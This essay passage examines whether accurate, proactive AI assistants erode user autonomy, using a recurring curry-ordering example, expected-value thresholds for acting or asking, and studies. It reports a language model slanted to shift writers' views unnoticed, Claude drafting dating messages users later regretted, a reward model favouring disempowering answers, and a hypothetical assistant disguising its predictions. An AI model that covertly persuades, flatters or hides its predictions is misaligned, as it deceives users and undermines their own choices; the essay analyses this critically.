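A suggestion alone could have a weaker version of this effect. André and colleagues note that when recommendations are well targeted, the first option a shopper sees is more likely to be good enough, so she is less likely to compare it with others. More accurate recommendations should strengthen this tendency. This is probably the best reason to think that accuracy itself could reduce people's autonomy without making them feel less autonomous.

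An assistant can narrow its user's tastes, but so can habit, and an assistant can also widen them by suggesting a Georgian restaurant the user would never have found. The effect depends partly on what the company rewards. If it rewards the assistant only for orders the user accepts, the assistant has an incentive to keep suggesting familiar dishes. Rewarding successful surprises as well removes that incentive. People have always acquired tastes from what their parents, friends and local shops offered them, so an assistant's influence on a taste doesn't make it inauthentic.

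### Does judgement need exercise?

John Stuart Mill gave a different reason to worry in *On Liberty* (1859). He argued that people use their powers of perception, judgement and self-control only when they make choices, and that these powers, like muscles, are "improved only by being used". Mill granted that others could guide a man along a good path and keep him out of harm's way without his using any of these powers, but asked "what will be his comparative worth as a human being?"

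The user of a perfect assistant would be in much the same position as this man. One practical danger is that the user may choose badly when the assistant is unavailable or wrong. How serious this is depends on whether practice at one kind of choice improves another, and choosing a curry every Friday probably does little to prepare anyone to choose a career. Mill's question about worth raises a separate objection. He valued people's part in shaping their own lives as well as the results, so an assistant that made fewer mistakes would not have satisfied him.

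The legal scholar Cass Sunstein defends delegation in *Choosing Not to Choose* (2015). He argues that people have limited time and attention, and that leaving some decisions to others lets them concentrate on the ones they care about. If the woman spends ten minutes choosing dinner each Friday, delegating it would save her more than eight hours over 50 weeks. Sunstein adds that forcing people to choose when they would rather not can be paternalistic, because it overrides their decision not to choose. A doctor may not be respecting a patient's autonomy if he insists that she choose her own treatment after she has asked him to pick.

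Sunstein favours active choice where people need to learn, and he worries that defaults built from someone's past choices could close off new interests. His argument for delegating choices gives little support to an assistant that starts ordering things without being asked. It also depends on people spending the time they save on something more important, when they may spend it watching videos that another algorithm picked.

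Sunstein and Mill disagree most about which skills a person can safely lose. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude, argues that losing a skill matters only if the person needs it to see the world accurately, to judge what matters to her or to act on her values. Someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS, for example, isn't disempowered. Mill could accept this test and reply that working out what one wants is one of the skills a person needs in this way. If so, a person could safely let an assistant compare prices for her, but should be more careful about letting it decide what she cares about.

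### Waiting for the assistant

People might depend more on an assistant as its timing improves, because they have more reason to wait for its help. In *Sensing What Surveys Miss*, Liu, Karoui and colleagues (2026) varied how well software anticipated when people needed help. Their 32 participants answered general-knowledge questions, such as how a turbocharger works, while the researchers recorded their mouse movements and skin conductance, which rises with sweating. The software learned each person's signs of difficulty and offered an explanation from a language model when it predicted they were struggling. In other rounds, the researchers deliberately mistimed the offers or made them at random.

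Participants answered 62% of the questions correctly when the offers were well timed, compared with 51% and 55% in the other rounds and 41% at baseline. Thirty of the 32 participants didn't find the assistant disruptive. In interviews, 22 favoured having the system start helping on its own, and only three asked for more control.

Some participants had also begun to rely on the help. One, who got less of it in a later round, said "I kept waiting for it". Another was frustrated when help she had expected didn't come. Liu and colleagues interpret this as a subtle shift of agency from the user to the system. They suggest that well-timed help builds trust, which makes people rely on the system more. If they are right, better anticipation could make people more dependent even as they enjoy it more.

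The interviews are only weak evidence of this, because waiting for a free explanation is a sensible way to do well in a quiz and needn't mean that someone has stopped thinking for herself. Liu and colleagues didn't measure how free participants felt, or whether those who got well-timed help did worse later without it. The software also predicted only when people were stuck, not what they wanted. Waiting for an assistant to tell you what you feel like eating is a more worrying kind of dependence than waiting for a tutor's hint.

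### Borrowed opinions and borrowed words

An assistant that finishes people's sentences can also change what they think. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a short post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote without help, and others received suggestions from a language model that the researchers had set up to favor one side. People with a slanted assistant were more likely to support that side in their posts, and their answers to a later survey shifted the same way. Many of them didn't notice the assistant's slant.

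This is better evidence of an unnoticed loss of autonomy than the research on defaults, because the participants' opinions changed and they often couldn't have said why. But it is evidence about persuasion, since the model's suggestions favored the same view whatever each person had been about to write. A more accurate assistant would have suggested what each writer already thought, so it should have changed fewer minds, though it might have made people surer of views they had never examined.

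Sharma and colleagues looked for similar losses in ordinary use. To avoid reading users' private messages, they had software classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude. On their definition, people are disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements aren't authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. A conversation rarely reveals what someone values or does next, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for these harms.

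Severe cases were rare. The most common type, the potential for distorted beliefs, appeared in about 1 in 1,300 conversations, and the potential for distorted actions appeared in about 1 in 6,000, according to BOOM's *Anthropic Paper Flags ‘Disempowerment’ Risks in Real-World AI Chats*. Rates were much higher when people discussed relationships or their way of life. In a sample of conversations that users had rated, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues don't know why, but the people who submit ratings may have changed.

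In one pattern, users asked Claude what to say to someone they were dating and apparently sent its answers almost word for word. They came back for the next message, sometimes through more than a hundred exchanges. Claude supplied the emojis and told them how many hours to wait before replying. Some users later regretted sending messages Claude had drafted and wrote things like "it wasn't me".

Most users seem to have been pleased at the time. They gave a thumbs-up to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment more often than to conversations in general. But The Decoder's *Anthropic study shows how users develop emotional dependency on Claude* reports that approval fell below the usual level when there were signs that users had acted on Claude's judgements or scripts. Anthropic found that the exception was users who had come to believe something false and appeared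 to act on it, who kept rating the conversations highly. A false belief that people still hold is harder for them to regret than a message that didn't sound like them.

These ratings come only from users who chose to give them, and a thumbs-up measures approval, not how free someone feels. Still, they are a strong reason not to assume that a satisfied user's autonomy is intact. They also matter for training, because developers often train assistants using a second model that predicts which answers people will prefer. Sharma and colleagues found that one such model, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, sometimes scored the more disempowering response higher.

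*Disempowerment patterns in real world AI usage*, Anthropic's summary of the study, reports that the users involved most often sought guidance actively and repeatedly, so Claude usually wasn't anticipating what they wanted. The harm came from users handing over their judgement or from flattery, and neither requires an assistant that knows its user well.

One of Sharma and colleagues' examples suggests that accurate prediction could prevent some of this harm. They imagine someone who values a forest but is short of time, so she asks an AI to write her public comment on a plan to clear it. If the comment misstates her position, her action no longer fits her values. An assistant that predicted her views more accurately would have written what she believed.

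But the assistant has to predict what the user would still agree with after reflection. Suppose that after an argument, a woman asks an assistant whether she should leave her boyfriend. The assistant could predict very accurately which answer would earn a thumbs-up that evening, and give her an answer she would have rejected after a night's sleep.

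## When should an assistant act, ask or wait?

Once an assistant has predicted what someone wants, it can act on the prediction, ask first or wait for instructions. In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), the Microsoft researcher Eric Horvitz proposed a rule for choosing among these options. He built it into LookOut, a program that helped people schedule meetings from their email.

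When someone opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability that she would want to check her calendar or make an appointment. It had learned to do this from about 1,000 emails, half of them relevant to a calendar. If the probability was high, LookOut opened the calendar and filled in an appointment for her to edit and save. If it was moderate, LookOut asked whether she wanted help, and if it was low, LookOut did nothing unless she clicked its icon.

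Horvitz's rule is to choose the option with the highest expected value, which is the sum of the values of its possible results, each multiplied by its probability. The thresholds between waiting, asking and acting therefore depend on circumstances. The program should be surer before it acts when the user is concentrating on something else, because an unwanted action is worse then. If she is in a hurry, failing to help does more harm, so the program can act with less certainty.

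In a simplified version, let p be the probability that the user wants the action, b its benefit to her, e the harm from an unwanted action, and q the total burden of an offer, including the interruption. If waiting has a value of zero, acting has an expected value of pb − (1−p)e and offering has an expected value of pb − q.

Suppose, for illustration, that having the Friday curry ordered is worth $10 to the woman, an order she doesn't want costs her $20 in wasted food and annoyance, and an offer to order costs her $1 in interruption. Offering is then better than waiting if the chance that she wants the curry is above 10%, and ordering without asking is better than offering if that chance is above 95%. So the older assistant, which is right 92% of the time, should offer, while the improved one, which is right 98% of the time, should order.

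### Adding a cost for not having chosen

Horvitz assumed that asking before a wanted action is typically worth less to the user than simply doing it. That may be false for someone who likes to choose. To allow for her, let a be the cost of not having chosen, which she bears whenever the assistant acts first. Acting is now worth

pb − (1−p)e − a

and it beats offering only if (1−p)e + a is less than q.

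| Chance she wants the curry | Cost of not having chosen | Value of acting | Value of offering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 92% | $0.50 | $7.10 | $8.20 |
| 98% | $0.50 | $8.90 | $8.80 |
| 99% | $0.50 | $9.20 | $8.90 |
| 99% | $2.00 | $7.70 | $8.90 |
| 100% | $2.00 | $8.00 | $9.00 |

As the assistant improves, the expected harm from its mistakes shrinks to nothing. The pre-emption claim implies that the harm from users not having chosen for themselves stays the same, so if that harm is greater than the inconvenience of an offer, no level of accuracy justifies acting first.

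If the accuracy claim is true, a rises with p. Suppose a is $0.50 when the assistant is right 98% of the time but $1.20 when it is right 99.5% of the time. The 98% assistant should order the curry, and the 99.5% assistant should go back to asking. An offer also shows the woman that the assistant has predicted what she wants, so on this view q might rise too. If q is high enough, the assistant should keep quiet.

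The benefit b doesn't affect the choice between acting and asking, because she gets her curry either way. So a company can't justify skipping the question by pointing out how useful the action is. Its usefulness is a reason to act or ask rather than wait.

This depends on her answering every offer correctly. If she misses one message in five because she is driving or asleep, an offer from an assistant that is 99% accurate is worth only $6.92, and acting without asking is better even if losing the choice costs her $2. If she presses "yes" without reading, the offer costs her a dollar and prevents no mistakes, and it is doubtful that she has chosen anything.

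Nobody knows how large *a* is for a real dinner. The average premium of 5% that Freundt and colleagues measured would be $1 on a $20 dinner, which equals the cost assumed here for an offer, but the median premium would be under 20 cents. For people who would pay to have somebody else choose, *a* is negative, and an assistant that keeps asking makes them worse off.

The assistant could also ask once whether to order the curry every Friday it expects her to want it. Spread over 50 weeks, the $1 cost of asking comes to two cents a week. If she agrees and still likes the arrangement, she has chosen to delegate, and the value of a should fall close to zero. The improved assistant is then worth about $9.40 a week, compared with $8.80 if it asks every time. The older one should still ask each week, because its mistakes would cost her more than the questions. For routine purchases, asking about the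 arrangement is probably the most useful idea to come from the calculation, though the assistant would have to check now and then that she hasn't changed her mind.

### What happens when an assistant offers more often?

The rule uses a single number for q, but how much an offer burdens the user depends heavily on how and when it arrives. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Need Help?*, tested this with 65 students who could program. Each spent 20 minutes with an ordinary chat assistant and 20 with one of three proactive versions, chosen at random. All the assistants used the same language model.

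| Version | What it did | Gain in tests passed over ordinary chat | Share who preferred it to ordinary chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggest | Showed three suggestions, at least 20 seconds apart | 18% | 90% |
| Suggest and preview | Did the same, and could show its changes in the student's code for her to accept or reverse | 12% | 80% |
| Persistent | Showed five suggestions, as little as five seconds apart | 12% | 47% |

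The persistent version helped students pass about as many extra tests as the version with previews, but they liked it far less, calling it "distracting" and "annoying". They seem to have opened more of its suggestions and copied fewer, although these differences weren't statistically significant. A company that measured only completed work would have missed the students' dissatisfaction.

The persistent version waited less, showed more and lacked some of the guiding prompts, so the experiment can't show which change put people off. The ordinary chat also couldn't see the student's code, and some students liked the proactive versions because those had the context of their work. Part of the 90% may therefore reflect a preference for an assistant with that context, regardless of who starts the conversation. Chen and colleagues asked students which assistant they found useful, but not how free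 they felt.

All three versions waited while a student was typing, but stepped in at once if her code failed. LookOut also adjusted its timing. Horvitz found that people took longer to be ready to schedule anything when an email was long, so LookOut waited longer before making an offer. It could also learn an individual user's pace from their behaviour. If the user didn't respond, it displayed an apology and disappeared.

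An assistant that accurately predicts when to ask can make its offers less disruptive. If it learns to ask about dinner when the woman is putting on her coat instead of when she is in a meeting, q might fall from $1 to 30 cents. Acting would then be better than offering only if the assistant were more than 98.5% confident, even if she put no value on choosing. A more accurate assistant may therefore have more reason to ask.

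### A question or a finished sentence

Writing is a better test of autonomy because writers presumably care about making their own decisions. In *Proactive AI as a Catalyst for Creativity?*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked 15 people to outline two stories, spending 45 minutes on each, with help from what appeared to be an AI. A hidden person chose the suggestions, usually from drafts by a language model. This person could see the writer's face and screen and hear her think aloud, and so had far more information about her than most software would.

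For one story, the helper sent sentences that continued the plot, and the writer could add one to her draft by clicking "Apply". For the other, the helper sent questions and ideas that she couldn't paste in. Writers reported significantly more autonomy and ownership with the questions and ideas, and felt that the AI had contributed less. They also found the work more mentally demanding and felt more pressed for time.

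In a study of 15 writers, ready-made sentences left writers feeling less autonomous than questions did, although one writer felt more in control with the sentences. Every sentence needed the writer's approval, and the sentences were as easy to ignore as the questions because both appeared in the same side panel. Approving or rejecting finished work doesn't seem to give people as much autonomy as a prompt to produce the work themselves. This is an early result because the sample was small and the survey item combined autonomy with control over the creative process.

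The extra effort of answering an assistant's questions matters too. Someone outlining a novel may welcome it, while someone who is hungry on a Friday night probably doesn't want the assistant to ask her to reflect on her choice of dinner.

Other designers try to protect writers by making suggestions easy to ignore. In *Designing Proactive Thought Partners for Writing*, writers dismissed most suggestions by continuing to type. For *AToM CoWriter*, Yoshida, Tateno and colleagues (2026) built a tool that prepares up to three kinds of help when a writer pauses, then shows a discreet notification that she can open when she likes. In a study of 11 writers, they found some benefits over ordinary prompting for expressing and exploring ideas, but also tensions over timing and control. In a second study, 10 writers engaged much more with the suggestions when the tool also used their typing and editing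 to infer whether they were, for example, planning or revising.

It is plausible that people feel freer when they can ignore a suggestion without effort. But neither team compared quiet suggestions with identical ones that required an answer, so neither tested this directly. Yin and colleagues' result also suggests that being easy to ignore isn't enough, because a suggestion's content also matters.

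### Letting the user set the trigger

In *How Users Perceive Mixed-Initiative AI*, Luo, Caetano and colleagues (2026) gave 66 people sliding-block puzzles in which they had to clear a path for a red car. A third had no help, and another third could press a button to have software make some of the moves. The rest chose beforehand how long they would be idle before the software stepped in and how many moves it would then make. Each puzzle started with a budget of $3, which fell by one cent per second and five cents for each move the software made.

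The button and timer groups made similar progress and used similar amounts of help. On a seven-point scale, the timer group rated the software's helpfulness at 5.0 on average, compared with 4.1 for the button group. This difference was statistically significant only after the researchers adjusted for how often people used help or how far they got. Some participants said the timer's help came when they were stuck, and one described it as "a gentle nudge rather than taking over completely".

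The timer's software moved a car without being asked at that moment, but the person had set the rule and could stop the software midway. The timer is therefore like the standing permission to order a curry, and the result is mildly encouraging for that kind of arrangement. The experiment can't show that the result depended on people setting the rule themselves, because nobody in it had a timer set by the software.

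Most participants who had no help said they would have liked a small hint at a difficult point, often a single move. Of the 12 who planned their moves systematically, ten preferred to ask for help, while five of the nine who worked by trial and error preferred help to arrive after failed attempts. A single level of initiative would have disappointed most of one group or the other.

### Which remedies have people tested?

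Designers have proposed many ways to preserve a user's sense of autonomy but have tested few of them by asking users how free they feel.

Approval prompts are the main safeguard in the agents now on sale, but several results suggest that they preserve only part of what people value. Harari and Amir's participants found an unrequested offer about as threatening as a finished draft, and the writers in Yin and colleagues' study felt less autonomous when given sentences to approve than when given questions. We still lack an experiment in which the same assistant takes the same correct action with and without approval, and people then report whether the choice felt like theirs. Even without that evidence, approval may be worth having because it prevents serious mistakes.

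Users have asked for control over how much an assistant does unprompted, but there is less experimental support for it. Horvitz let LookOut's users set the probabilities at which it would ask or act, but didn't report whether this made them feel more in control. Several students in Chen and colleagues' study wanted to switch proactive help on and off or change how often it came, but none of the versions allowed it. According to OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026), its dots have "Custom Rules" for a user's preferences and a separate check before they act, but a product description can't show how users respond. Many people also never change a setting, so the default would still determine how much most assistants do.

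An undo button makes mistakes less harmful, so an assistant following Horvitz's original rule would act without asking far more often. If the woman can cancel an unwanted curry for free, the loss from a wrong order might fall from $20 to $2, for the bother of cancelling. The assistant should then order whenever it is more than 50% sure, instead of 95%. Cancelling the order wouldn't give her back the experience of having chosen. Chen and colleagues' students could reverse previewed changes, but the version with previews did no better than the one without. Luo and colleagues gave a stop button to everyone who had help, so they couldn't compare help with and without one. Neither experiment shows how undo affects the sense of autonomy.

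Giving reasons seems more promising. The software in the puzzle experiment always took a shortest route to the solution, yet some participants thought its moves were random, and one suspected it of choosing wrong moves on purpose. Several asked for explanations. So an assistant can be accurate and still look incompetent to someone who can't see what it's doing. Luo and colleagues didn't test explanations. The best evidence for giving reasons is still Ge and Jiang's detergent experiment, in which reasons made a default feel less compelling but also more influential.

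Offering several options instead of one is still mostly a proposal. Some of Chen and colleagues' students wanted to see several ways of solving a problem. When LookOut couldn't identify the day of a meeting, it showed the whole week, following Horvitz's principle that an unsure program should do less but do it correctly. An assistant could likewise show the woman three dishes when it isn't confident about the curry. In the Alibaba experiment, two recommendations did better than one, but only as a way to sell more.

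Changing the wording has the most experimental support. Milder language provokes somewhat less reactance, a "freedom cue" made shoppers feel slightly freer, and people stuck to their favourites more when researchers called their choices "consistent" rather than "predictable". Most of these experiments involved adverts, health messages or shops, so the effects might be smaller for an assistant that someone uses every day. Wording is also easy to change, which makes it tempting to change nothing else. But asking "Shall I order the usual?" makes things worse if the assistant places the order whatever the user answers.

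### Dinner, gifts and apologies

How much people mind not having chosen probably depends much more on the task than on the assistant. In *Sensible Agent*, Lee, Li and colleagues (2025) asked 12 people at Google when they would want an assistant in smart glasses to anticipate their needs. Participants wanted it for repetitive, predictable activities, where they were tired of repeating the same command. One participant, who takes the bus every day and plays music on Spotify, thought the agent should learn this habit and suggest the music at the start of the ride. The participant asked for a suggestion, although the music could have started automatically without much harm.

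In a later test with 10 people, Lee and colleagues found that users preferred an assistant whose suggestions they could answer with little effort, such as by nodding, to one that needed spoken commands. Nodding is much less awkward on a bus than giving commands aloud to one's glasses. When users can approve routine choices this easily, an assistant may have little reason to act without asking.

Goutier and colleagues' scenario experiment suggested that tasks tied to someone's identity or values are different. People already make this distinction with one another. Many people who wouldn't mind a colleague reordering the printer paper would mind if he wrote their wedding vows.

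A task isn't routine just because an assistant can predict it accurately. Suppose a man has given $100 to the same hospice every December since his father died there. An assistant could predict the next donation with 99% confidence, and the money would help the hospice just as much if the assistant sent it. But he may give partly to remember his father, and he can't do that if he only learns of the donation afterwards. Making the donation himself might be worth $50 to him, so the assistant should at most remind him that it is December.

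Apologies are a harder case. An assistant that accurately predicts what someone would apologize for, and how, might save a friendship when that person is too proud or busy to start. But an apology is supposed to show that the person has thought about what he did. If the assistant sends one unasked, it may mislead the friend about him, harming someone whose interests weren't considered in the decision. Here an assistant should probably do no more than ask a question such as "Do you want to talk to Sam about last night?"

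An assistant can't decide whether to act, ask or wait just by accurately predicting what a person wants. It also needs to predict how much the person minds not choosing, and mistakes in that prediction may be harder to spot. Companies could start by grouping tasks into those users are generally happy to hand over and those they aren't, then let each user move tasks between the groups.

### What developers tell their assistants

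Two leading developers publish documents describing how they want their models to behave, and both documents rely more on judgement than on fixed thresholds. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) mostly describes factors for Claude to weigh, along with a few things it should never do. Anthropic acknowledges that specific rules make a model's actions easier to predict and test, but worries that a model will apply them badly in situations nobody anticipated.

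Under the January 2026 text, Claude should respect users' right to decide matters within their own lives. The text also includes an example of going beyond a request. If Claude is fixing one bug and notices others, it should point them out but need not fix them. This anticipates the user's wish for working code without taking over the rest of the job. Applied to dinner, this would favour suggesting a meal over ordering one.

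OpenAI revised its equivalent document, the Model Spec, on 29 October 2026, and made human agency one of its five main values. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that this means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. By that definition, an assistant would be failing if it left a user feeling free and contented but less able to decide what she wanted.

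The Spec also has a new passage on how models should use conversations, memories and other context to understand what people intend and prefer. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgement where their instructions give no guidance, while staying faithful to human intent and oversight. A model may therefore go beyond a literal request. Under an earlier version, from September 2025, models were to act within a scope of autonomy agreed with the user. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, considers the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice.

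The two companies seem to take similar approaches to this question. Both want a model to work out what people really want while leaving them the right to decide. These aims can conflict, as when an assistant knows that the woman wants curry but not whether she wants it ordered. That case is difficult, and Mowshowitz complains that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases.

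OpenAI also lets developers direct an application within limits it sets, and lets users direct the model's work within those limits. A delivery company that earns money from each order might prefer its assistant to act at 80% confidence when its customers would choose 98%. General support for human agency may not settle whether the company or its customers should choose the threshold.

Anthropic acknowledges that Claude's behaviour might not always reflect the ideals in its constitution. An outsider could check whether a model waits for permission by giving it the same correct prediction in many situations, with and without permission to act on it, and counting how often it acts.

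### Hiding a correct guess

If people dislike being predicted, a company could hide its predictions from them, as retailers have done for years. In a 2012 article for *The New York Times Magazine*, Charles Duhigg reported that the American chain Target had learned to predict which customers were pregnant. A booklet full of baby products would have disturbed some women, so Target placed adverts for things like lawnmowers beside the nappies to make the selection look random. An executive told Duhigg that women used the coupons as long as they didn't think anyone had spied on them.

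An assistant could disguise its prediction in the same way, by listing the curry between two dishes it knows the woman dislikes or by delaying its message until the guess looks like a coincidence. Her sense of autonomy might stay intact, but it would rest on a false belief about how the list was made, and she couldn't object to a prediction she didn't know about.

The calculation with a is open to this objection. If a counts only what the woman feels, a company can reduce it by deceiving her, and under the rule the assistant should then act more often as the deception improves. One answer is to count her actual autonomy as well as her feelings, though nobody has a good way to put that in dollars. A simpler answer is to treat honesty as a limit on what the assistant may do and apply the rule only to the remaining options. The January text of Anthropic's constitution contains a test that would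 help, and that the lawnmowers fail: if Claude is influencing someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing, something has probably gone wrong.

An assistant can sometimes leave a prediction unmentioned without concealing it. A waiter who remembers a customer's usual order needn't announce it as she walks in, and an app that told her its every prediction would be tiresome. Suppose an assistant correctly predicts that she will order the curry. If it tells her that the curry is consistent with her past orders, it has disclosed roughly what it knows. But if she asks whether it predicted her choice and it replies only that her order was consistent, it is dodging the question.

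Telling users what an assistant has predicted may do little harm if Michaelsen's findings on disclosed nudges also apply to predictions. But designers shouldn't assume they do, because a personal prediction could be more unsettling than a pre-ticked box.

Users of LookOut, a 1999 email assistant, could set it to act only when they clicked and to show a small red tick on its icon whenever it would otherwise have stepped in. They could move the cursor over the icon to see a summary of what it would have done, or carry on reading their email.
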